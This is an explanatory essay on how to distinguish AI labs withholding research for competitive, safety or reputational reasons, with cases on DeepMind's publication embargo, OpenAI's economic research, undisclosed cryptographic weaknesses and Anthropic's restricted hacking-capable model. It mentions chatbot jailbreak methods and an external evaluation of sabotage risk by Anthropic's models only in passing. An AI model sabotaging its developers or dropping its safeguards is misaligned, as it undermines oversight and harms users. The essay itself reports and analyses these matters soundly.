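# Withholding AI research for competitive advantage and for safety: how the two differ and how to tell them apart

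## Two reasons to withhold research, and the questions that separate them

AI companies publish some of their research and withhold the rest, which ranges from training methods and test results to whole models that only their own staff may use. They withhold work mainly because rivals could copy it or because it could do harm once it spreads. Both reasons can apply to the same research, and the second sounds better in public, so regulators, customers and other researchers often cannot tell which one led a company to withhold it.

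Suppose a lab finds a way to train a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with 40 percent less computing power and no loss of quality. It uses the method for its next model and publishes nothing about it. Its managers may expect rivals to need a year to find the method, during which the lab can undercut their prices. Or its safety staff may have warned that the method would put a strong model within reach of groups who cannot afford one today, some of whom would use it to write malware, and the managers may have agreed to keep quiet even if it hurts the business. Or both arguments may have come up in the same meeting, and nobody had to choose between them because they led to the same decision. In all three cases, an outsider sees only that the lab has not published a paper.

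*Competitive secrecy* is withholding research because rivals could use it to catch up or win customers. *Safety-motivated non-publication* is withholding research because its spread could cause harm, regardless of who gains or loses commercially. When commercial interest and safety both support withholding, the decision has a *mixed motive*.

Even if the lab had both motives, one of them may have been decisive. The lab might have hidden the method even if it had no commercial value, or the managers might have already decided based on the sales forecast and added the talk of malware afterward. In principle, one could test this by removing one reason and seeing whether the lab would still withhold the method. Outsiders can't run that test, so they have to look for evidence that each motive would leave. Trade secret law doesn't help them distinguish the motives. A trade secret is information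 that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes steps to protect, and the lab's method fits that description whatever the reason for withholding it.

Both motives can be legitimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, but notes that low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study AI systems. Competitive secrecy also has a longer history in the field. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) observed that AI researchers who withheld results usually did so over intellectual property, for instance to keep another group from beating them to a later result, and asked whether security might also be a reason. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019)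 points out that the Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for AI, supports both openness and restriction. One principle calls for AI research to stay open to all, while another calls it prudent to restrict publication when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety. The second principle describes safety-motivated withholding well, because it considers the likelihood and severity of misuse and not commercial gain.

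### Information hazards and the acceleration argument

Much of the vocabulary for the safety motive comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from the spread of true information. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* arises when a capable reader can work out how to cause harm even without the specifics, from the general approach or just from learning that the thing is possible. An *attention hazard* arises when someone points out a danger that was already public, making it easier for an attacker to find.

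A method for getting a chatbot to drop its safeguards could pose three kinds of hazard, none of which depends on who sells more chatbots. The exact prompts would be a data hazard, and the general method would be an idea hazard. A lecture on why an old, half-forgotten version of the method still works would be an attention hazard.

But Bostrom's definition is broad enough to include commercial loss. A *competitiveness hazard* is the risk that a competitor learns something and grows stronger at one's expense, and the loss of a firm's intellectual property is a special case. A company can therefore call a result an information hazard without specifying whether it fears harm to the public or to its market share.

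Unlike the chatbot attack, the cheaper training method cannot be used to hurt anyone directly. Any harm comes later, after other people have built something with it. Bostrom calls this a *development hazard*, in which progress in a field produces new capabilities that have bad consequences regardless of who is competing with whom. If the harm is that one particular rival grows stronger, he classes it with the competitive risks instead. He concedes that this line is somewhat vague and that some technologies fall on both sides of it.

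The safety case for hiding the training method is the *acceleration argument*. Publishing capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more capable rather than safer or better understood, speeds up other developers. Nobody yet knows how to make very powerful systems reliably safe, so the extra speed is dangerous and the research should stay unpublished.

One safety argument for withholding research is that publishing it would help rivals move faster. People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether this argument is sound. Either way, it makes the safety and competitive motives harder to tell apart, because a company that cares only about profit also wants to keep rivals from moving faster.

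Bostrom's later *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) brings the two motives closer still. It treats the gain in speed from openness as a fairly weak consideration and gives more weight to the narrowing gap between developers. Suppose that a control mechanism takes six months to build and test once the rest of a system is finished. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop for those six months, but one with rivals just behind it would lose its lead by stopping. If there are enough rivals, at least one will probably go ahead without the mechanism. Likewise, only a developer with some lead can adopt safety measures that make its system slower or weaker without falling behind.

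On this view, a large lead is itself a kind of safety measure, so the leading company can describe almost anything that protects its lead as a contribution to safety. It may be right, but only if it uses the lead to proceed more cautiously, and a company that intends to use its lead to gain market share can make the same argument.

A research lead can also leak to competitors. Bostrom's 2011 paper describes a country that is already far ahead in weapons and keeps inventing new ones. Its enemies eventually copy them, and both sides may simply reach more destructive wars sooner. A lab that hides a training method but sells the resulting model could be in a similar position, since competitors can study the product and hire the lab's staff. Meanwhile, the lab's own research may speed up. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which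 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. Participants suggested that keeping them internal could accelerate the owner's research. These are forecasts from a small group, but they point to a gap in the acceleration argument, because a company that withholds research to avoid speeding up others can still speed up its own work.

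Some facts raise both the commercial worry and the acceleration worry. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers what companies should reveal about the models they use in-house for AI research and similar work. One possible disclosure is the share of computing power that goes to those models. Publishing it could give competitors sensitive business information, and news of a sharp rise could press them to automate their own research faster. A company that withheld the figure for either reason would be keeping it from the same competitors.

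Claims of direct danger are also much easier to check than claims about acceleration. An expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement can try the chatbot attack and see whether it works. No laboratory test can settle whether publishing the training method would cause harm, because that depends on whether rivals would adopt it, whether their systems would improve sooner than they otherwise would, whether safety work would fall behind as a result, and whether something would then go wrong.

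### Methods, capabilities and risks

Bostrom's 2017 paper treats openness as having several dimensions. A developer can be open in one and closed in another, and the right policy may differ between them. For AI companies, it helps to separate methods, facts about how capable a system is, and evidence about its risks.

Methods are the algorithms, source code and training recipes. Rivals can build with them directly, and the acceleration argument is mainly about them. Bostrom thought that sharing methods would make the race closer but would do little harm while very advanced AI was far off, since anything published early would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. That qualification is weaker now than it was in 2017.

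Facts about capability include benchmark scores and the finding that a model can break into a computer network unaided. A rival can do less with a score than with source code, and governments and the public need such facts to prepare. Still, a striking result shows competitors what is possible and may encourage them to pursue it. Bostrom judged that this kind of openness has mixed effects.

Evidence about risks covers safety test results, incident records and known failures of safeguards. Bostrom considered openness about risks and safety techniques plainly good, provided it doesn't give away too much else. However, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that some research on how models withstand deliberate attack is safer unpublished, because attackers could use it to defeat the defences. It describes work on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model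 computes its answers) as relatively unproblematic to publish.

The lab with the cheaper training method could therefore keep the method secret, announce the 40 percent saving and publish all its safety tests. The announcement would still tell rivals that a saving of that size is possible. But the acceleration argument would hardly explain hiding the safety tests as well.

In practice, companies tend to do the opposite. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Twelve published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Some of the other nine may have failed to run the tests rather than hidden the results. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since capability scores help sell a model while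 reported risks could expose its maker to lawsuits. Neither incentive concerns keeping dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it.

The average score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may reflect changes in measurement, since more than half of the indicators were new, some were stricter, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. The disclosures about computing power are more informative. Only IBM and Writer, a firm that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much they used for the final training run, and the developers whose models probably used the most revealed the least. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may deliberately withhold this information because they see their investment in computing as a competitive advantage. That is plausible, but a developer who sincerely believed the acceleration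 argument would also be most secretive about its largest models.

### Partial withholding

A company that sees a reason to withhold research can usually choose something between publishing all of it and publishing nothing. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes this range of options. The company can set an *embargo*, a fixed period during which its researchers may not publish a finished paper. It can use *staged release*, publishing a model or result in steps while watching for misuse, or *redaction*, removing passages from a document before others read it. It can also show the complete work to a chosen few. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* raised this last option for AI research on hacking, which trusted organisations could use to find weaknesses in software but which might do harm if it circulated widely.

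Charnock and colleagues examine such options for models in internal use and conclude that developers can meet most commercial and security objections to disclosure without coming close to total secrecy. A company could tell auditors and regulators at once how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. It could publish rough summaries of its computing budget and share the exact figures under a confidentiality agreement. Some of this already happens with *external evaluators*, outside organisations that assess a company's models or safety practices, often with access to confidential information. For example, Anthropic gave internal materials to the evaluator METR and answered its questions for a report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

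Companies can describe even their security measures in outline. Eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index said enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other things. Charnock and colleagues admit that none of these arrangements removes the worry that a regulator or evaluator may dislike what they see in the confidential material.

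### Six questions to put to a company

Bostrom warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. But some of the hazards are real, so scepticism alone isn't enough to tell whether a company is withholding research for safety or for competitive advantage. Outsiders can learn more by asking questions that a company would answer differently depending on its motive.

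1. Does the withheld material track hazard or market value? A company that fears harm should hold back a dangerous result with no commercial use and be willing to publish a harmless one that rivals would love to have.
2. Who may still see it? Fear of misuse is no reason to hide the work from regulators, from trustworthy evaluators or from the people who could repair the problem.
3. What ends the withholding? A hazard may pass when someone fixes the flaw, and commercial value may pass when the product ships or rivals catch up, so the event that triggers publication is a clue.
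4. Does the company want its rivals to withhold too? If publication is dangerous then nobody should publish, whereas a company in search of an advantage does best when it stays silent and everyone else keeps talking.
5. What does the policy cost the company, and does it use the withheld work itself? Researchers like to publish, so secrecy can make hiring harder, but a company that builds its next product on the hidden method may get that cost back many times over.
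6. What happens to safety findings, and to findings that embarrass the company? Most safety findings do more good in public, and embarrassing ones mainly threaten the company's own reputation, so a company that publishes both is easier to believe about whatever it still keeps back.

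## Google DeepMind's embargo on generative AI papers

Google's limits on what its AI researchers may publish come close to pure competitive secrecy, and its executives have more or less said so in public. The limits mainly apply to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London start-up it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Both groups had published freely. In 2017 Google researchers described the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on it.

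ChatGPT's release in late 2022 surprised Google. Partly out of concern that its own papers had helped OpenAI, Google changed its publication rules early in 2023, and the Washington Post reported the change that May. According to Fox Business' summary of the report, *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, researchers could now release a paper only after the company had had the chance to build its findings into products. Google also sped up its product launches, which would shorten the wait. The rule as reported did not consider danger to the public, so even harmless findings had to wait, and risky ones could be published once the product had shipped.

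Around the same time, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, told an interviewer that the field would have to start thinking about "freeloaders", who read its research and contribute none of their own. He included nation states, which could reflect a worry about security, but calling them "freeloaders" is a complaint that they take without giving back.

By February 2025 senior people at Google were describing the practice openly. Jeff Dean, then the company's chief scientist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Google can publish a new result at once, put it into Gemini, its family of language models, and never publish it, or do something in between. His example of the middle course was a technique for taking good photographs in very low light, which Google put into its Pixel phones before publishing a full research paper. An earlier paper on night photography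 seems unlikely to have done any harm, so there is no need to explain the delay by safety concerns. Dean added that Google might never publish work it considers "super critical", and might describe other work without giving every detail.

Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, said in the same conversation that Google now published "a little less". He did not regret releasing the Transformer, partly because Google had probably needed to see what other companies did with such work to understand how big the opportunity was.

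### The rules reported in 2025

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it even harder to publish research. *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) relays that seven current and former DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the company wanted to protect its edge in AI. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals before publishing and that certain papers had to wait six months. Mora writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that the delay applied to work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) if DeepMind deemed it "strategic" or sensitive.

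ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes the embargo a little differently, as a delay of up to six months that managers sometimes imposed. It adds that some papers could not be published at all, including those that contained sensitive information about Gemini or compared it unfavourably with competitors. The rules are internal, so outsiders cannot check whether six months is a fixed term or a maximum. These accounts also do not give the number of papers that DeepMind delayed or refused, so it is hard to say how much research the public lost.

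Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and its release helped biologists around the world. But the reported embargo covers strategic work on generative AI, and there is no indication in these accounts that it applies to biology.

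The scientists who spoke to the Financial Times were anonymous, but Nicholas Carlini had already complained under his own name. Carlini, who studies how attackers can defeat machine-learning systems, left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years at Google. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become much harder over several years, and that he had published only by forcing his way through, whatever the rules said. He thinks research on security flaws should be open by default. He also wants scientific papers to be free of publicity language and legal hedging, which suggests that he disagreed about more than trade secrets.

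Carlini's account is useful because he had first-hand experience and spoke under his own name. But he kept the details of his complaints private and was joining a competitor. His account supports the claim that approval became harder, at least for security research, but does not establish the company's reasons.

### Google's defence

DeepMind said in 2025 that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). According to ITdaily, it acknowledged that the policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research with academics. A few weeks earlier, Dean had told Patel that Google publishes many papers at the big conferences and benefits from the field's progress like everyone else.

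*Shifting Tides*, a joshuaberkowitz.us blog post about the newspaper's story, gives another argument, that early clarity helps researchers avoid spending months on a paper the company will not approve. The reply in the Financial Times about security flaws was that DeepMind does not block papers on them and publishes them under a policy of *responsible disclosure*, which gives the maker of a flawed product time to fix it before the details come out.

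The claim about volume is plausible, but a lab can publish many papers and still withhold the few that rivals most want. Early clarity helps staff, but it doesn't explain why the company would refuse some papers. Responsible disclosure is the only safety argument of the three, and it applies to security flaws, so it can't justify holding back a new training method for six months.

In September 2026 the company also launched the DeepMind Institute, which aims to make complex research accessible to the public and to bring Google's researchers together with outsiders (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The institute may help more people understand the research Google releases, but it would not shorten an embargo.

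In January 2026, Hassabis attributed the industry's retreat from open research to "so much commercial pressure" and called it a shame, though an understandable one (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He could easily have offered a broader safety defence, since he had asked in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) how anyone could stop bad actors from repurposing general-purpose AI for harmful ends. A safety reason would have sounded better, so his admission is fairly strong evidence that the motive was commercial. Hassabis also said in the 2026 interview that slower progress "may be a good thing", and some people who worry about AI welcome DeepMind publishing less for that reason. But he was describing an effect of the secrecy, which he had already attributed to commercial pressure.

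### Reputation as a third motive

Commercial pressure explains the embargo on new methods better than it explains why DeepMind reportedly held back some other papers. A study in which Gemini does worse than a competitor's model makes Google look bad, but it gives the competitor little to build with and is unlikely to help a criminal unless it describes an exploitable flaw. Reputation is therefore a third motive for withholding research, separate from competitive secrecy and safety. It overlaps with the commercial motive because an embarrassing result can drive customers away, but the company is worried about its public image rather than about helping rivals develop their products.

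According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had also held back the disputed ChatGPT paper, which covered weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company that cared only about market share might have been glad to publish it. DeepMind reportedly did not want to appear "hostile", in the words of ITdaily. If so, the decision was about reputation, or about avoiding conflict with a rival that could easily publish something similar about Gemini.

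DeepMind's side denies blocking papers of this kind, but the two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A researcher whose paper is held until OpenAI fixes a flaw could see the delay as a block. A company with a sound disclosure policy could also make an exception when the flaw is in its main competitor's product. The dates would help distinguish these explanations, because under responsible disclosure the paper should come out once OpenAI has had a fair chance to fix the flaw. The press accounts don't identify the paper, so outsiders can't check whether it was ever published.

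Google's concern with reputation is older than ChatGPT. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, Reuters, 2020) described a new review for "sensitive topics", in addition to the company's standard review of papers. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. According to an internal page quoted in the article, seemingly inoffensive projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Some of that is ordinary caution, and research on sorting people by race can do harm, but asking researchers to soften findings about Google's own products mainly protects Google.

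The most recent dispute is over restrictions on criticism in general. In November 2026, Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) that DeepMind's London employees were increasingly frustrated by legal limits on what they may say. Their contracts contain clauses that restrict criticism for life, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google replied that it does not enforce the clause against former employees and that new employees now get a revised contract. The researchers want it to change the old contracts too. A confidentiality clause can protect technical secrets, so a ban on criticism must serve another purpose, most obviously protecting the company's reputation.

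OpenAI has faced a similar accusation over its economic research. In December 2025 WIRED reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing unfavourable findings, such as those on jobs that AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left that September, wrote in a farewell message that the economic research team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member of the team had left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who is known for political damage control.

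OpenAI had shown earlier signs of friction over publishing. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, said on leaving in October 2024 that the company reviewed its output from so many angles that it was hard to publish on everything he cared about. According to Fortune (2024), Sam Altman had rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company, before the board briefly removed him as chief executive in 2023.

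OpenAI denies suppressing research. Its spokesperson told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji, and that this work helps the public see both the benefits and where disruption may arise. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But eWeek reports that he also wrote that it was "not just a research institution" and that people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes of the technology it releases.

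A larger team can still withhold its more pessimistic results, so the first answer doesn't settle much. Kwon's message is more relevant, because Kwon accepts that OpenAI's position in the world affects how it handles such subjects. OpenAI does publish on job losses. In April 2026 its economists estimated that 18 percent of US jobs were at "relatively higher risk" in the near term, but judged that even these jobs were more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to be lost outright (Kollmeyer, *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*). That may simply be what they found. But an advocacy arm would also publish a reassuring study, so we can't tell from this one whether a less reassuring one exists.

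If WIRED's sources are right, though, reputation explains the case better than competition or safety. A forecast of job losses won't help a rival train a better model, and publishing one doesn't endanger people the way publishing instructions for malware would.

### Did the rules drive researchers away?

Researchers build their careers on publications, and one of the scientists who spoke to the Financial Times called a ban on publishing "a career killer". According to ITdaily, the restrictions were the direct reason some researchers left DeepMind. The claim that the rules drove some people away is therefore fairly well supported, but it is much less clear whether they explain DeepMind's wider trouble with recruitment.

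The figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two, Nolan reports. Its share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less appealing.

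Both measures can fall for reasons unrelated to researchers' unhappiness. A lab that hires 120 people and loses ten has a ratio of 12 to 1. If it then hires only 20 and loses ten again, the ratio drops to 2 to 1. DeepMind's share of hires also shrinks when competitors grow, and Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year from a small base, against 27 percent at DeepMind. The dates also don't separate the embargo's effect from that of other changes, because the ratio starts in the spring of 2023, just after Google merged its two labs and introduced the product-first rule, and about two years before the embargo became public.

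Current and former staff gave Nolan several other explanations, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier that month on stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout at DeepMind. Many older employees also disliked the move from open-ended science to product work. This explanation is especially hard to separate from the publication rules, because the move to product work and the rules came at the same time and for the same reason.

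In Zeki's breakdown by specialism, experts in language models and multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text) made up 19.2 percent of the people who left DeepMind over the past year and 15.6 percent of those who joined. DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the embargo on generative AI papers were pushing people out, but competition for staff is also fiercest in language models.

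The leavers' destinations fit less well with the idea that they left because of secrecy. A quarter joined Anthropic and 14 percent joined OpenAI. Yet according to The Information, a 2026 Stanford report found that both companies, like Google, no longer disclose their training code, the computing power they use or the size of their training datasets. Someone who wanted to publish new training methods would have gained little by moving, though a safety researcher might have gained more. Carlini chose Anthropic because, as far as he could tell, it treats safety work as research to publish and model training as product work to keep private, though he admits that he may have received special assurances.

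Showing that the embargo caused departures would require comparing researchers whose papers it held up with similar colleagues whose papers it did not, before and after the change. DeepMind could do this with its own records, but Zeki's public data does not show whose papers were refused.

### The six questions applied to the embargo

DeepMind seems to decide which papers to hold back based on their commercial value. Reports describe the delayed papers as "strategic", which refers to their worth to the company, and the delay applies to generative AI, where Google competes most directly with OpenAI. A policy based on safety would have to cover dangerous work in other fields and allow harmless work on language models to be published.

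The length of the embargo also fits protecting a commercial lead better than containing a hazard. Six months may be enough to put a method into the next version of Gemini, but how long a hazard lasts varies. If a company repairs a flaw within a week, the remaining months of delay benefit no one, and if the flaw is still open after six months, publication could do harm. Security researchers set deadlines too, but theirs normally run from the day they tell the vendor about the flaw and are meant to get it fixed. A fixed delay can also help with reputation, because a bad result for Gemini matters less once a newer model has replaced the one researchers tested. The argument is weaker if six months is only a maximum, as ITdaily's account implies, because managers could then fit the delay to each paper.

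Someone who accepts the acceleration argument could still defend the delay if Google used the lead for safety work. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to build, which would need a lead of about that length. But the reports describe the teams that build Gemini products getting more resources than those doing research.

Dean described putting results into Gemini without publishing them, so Google benefits from a method before others can use it. Withholding also frustrates researchers, which hurts Google, though the talent data can't show how much. In these interviews, Hassabis did not argue that rivals should stop publishing too. He regretted that the whole industry shares less, which is consistent with wanting to keep reading other people's papers.

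The press reports don't say whether regulators or external evaluators can see embargoed papers early. Early access for them would show some concern for safety, but it would not explain why everyone else has to wait.

DeepMind's treatment of safety findings is the hardest to judge. DeepMind says it publishes security flaws once the affected company has had time to fix them. But its scientists told the Financial Times that it blocked one such paper, on weaknesses in ChatGPT, and Carlini left because he found security research too hard to publish there. If the scientists are right, the commercial motive doesn't explain everything DeepMind withholds, since publishing that paper would have embarrassed Google's biggest rival.

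## The security weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in 2026

Withholding research is easiest to defend when it would reveal a security flaw. If a researcher publishes a way into a bank's servers before the bank can close it, criminals can use it the same day. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was so good at hacking. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had each found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet and would not publish their methods. The safety case for withholding is much stronger here than for DeepMind's embargo, but both companies also stood to gain from a reputation for having very powerful models.

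### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw in other people's software usually follow *coordinated disclosure*, also called responsible disclosure, which DeepMind cited. They first tell whoever can fix the flaw, then tell the public once it is fixed or a deadline has passed. Publication lets users check that they are protected and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake. Without a deadline, a company could keep a flaw secret forever and would have less reason to fix it.

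Researchers typically give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Google and Microsoft fell out in 2015 when Google disclosed a flaw under a rigid 90-day rule. AI companies now have disclosure policies because their models find flaws in other people's software. OpenAI set out its policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), expecting coordinated disclosure to become necessary as AI systems improved.

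Anthropic's time limits for withholding details of a security flaw are shorter than usual. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, the company aims to share details after 30 days for the two most serious classes of flaw and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch comes out. It can wait longer for a compelling security reason, and it tries not to send maintainers more reports than they can handle. As recently as June 2026, the security firm VulnCheck gave the limit as 90 days. A shorter limit makes sense if attackers with AI tools would soon find the same flaws, but it is hard on volunteer maintainers.

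### The December statement on cryptography

A flaw in a program usually affects one product, and its maker can patch it, but a weakness in the mathematics behind an encryption algorithm affects every product that relies on it. The lasting remedy is to replace the algorithm everywhere, in this case with *post-quantum cryptography*, a set of newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

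The public first heard of the problem from the US government on 2 December, when the NSA, the American agency that breaks foreign codes and helps protect US networks, issued a statement with two other agencies. They said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up the switch to the new standards. Nine technology companies urged everyone else to hurry too, according to *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning* (Eddy, 2026).

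Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. In recent months, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

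Both companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They said they would move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, starting with critical systems. A rushed migration is expensive, so this plan suggests that the companies believe their own warning.

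Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and the agency kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should switch by the end of 2030. The prime minister's office called the risk serious but not imminent (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*).

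That is good evidence that the hazard is real, but weaker evidence about the motive for keeping the details secret, because Whitehouse referred questions about that motive to the NSA.

It is also unclear how serious the weaknesses are. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government would say whether the weaknesses break the algorithms or only undermine the assumptions behind them. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

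VandeHei also reports that the government had been talking with the companies since the summer, including Google to a lesser extent. The administration asked them to pause this line of work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) reports that the NSA later denied slowing technology down and said it was helping to protect the companies from foreign spies. The companies argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

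A government's wishes are therefore another possible reason for withholding, alongside safety, competition and reputation. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could have its own interest in keeping the weaknesses secret, although telling everyone to replace the weak algorithms would tend to work against that interest. Because the companies consulted the government on what to disclose, outsiders can't tell how much they would have published otherwise.

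The secrecy also had drawbacks. Johnson describes how the lack of detail fed alarmed speculation that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some of the reactions, including a CoinDesk report that four bitcoin wallets, inactive since the currency's first year, moved their coins to safer addresses within hours of the warning. Even the bare announcement carried some risk, which in Bostrom's terms is an idea hazard, because capable attackers could learn from it that there was something to find. But few organisations would rush an expensive upgrade without a reason.

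### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had faced a related problem in April, when the danger came from a model that could keep finding new flaws. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn such flaws into complete, working attacks. Their co-authors include Nicholas Carlini, the security researcher who had left DeepMind the year before.

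Anthropic gave defenders access to the model first, through its Project Glasswing programme. The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

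When Anthropic itself found a flaw, it reported it to the people who maintained the software. For many flaws that were still unfixed, it also published a *cryptographic hash* of its report, a short string of characters computed from the text. Nobody can practically work back from the hash to the text, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This let Anthropic commit itself to a claim without helping attackers. But a hash can't show that a flaw is serious, so readers still had to wait for the details.

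Repairs have been much slower than discovery. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about one in eight. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes outside security firms that help sort the findings and notify maintainers, but the maintainers still have to write and test the repairs.

The programme initially required partners to keep their findings within it, and this secrecy was harder to justify. In May, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that Anthropic would let partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure. According to Tech Brew, an Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had asked for confidentiality. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that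 regulators had been privately pressing for wider sharing. Bank supervisors are unlikely to exploit a flaw, so the original rule probably protected the partners' reputations more than the public.

Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A sister model, Claude Mythos 5, remained limited to a small group of approved organisations. From then on, Anthropic restricted certain uses of its strongest models rather than the whole class.

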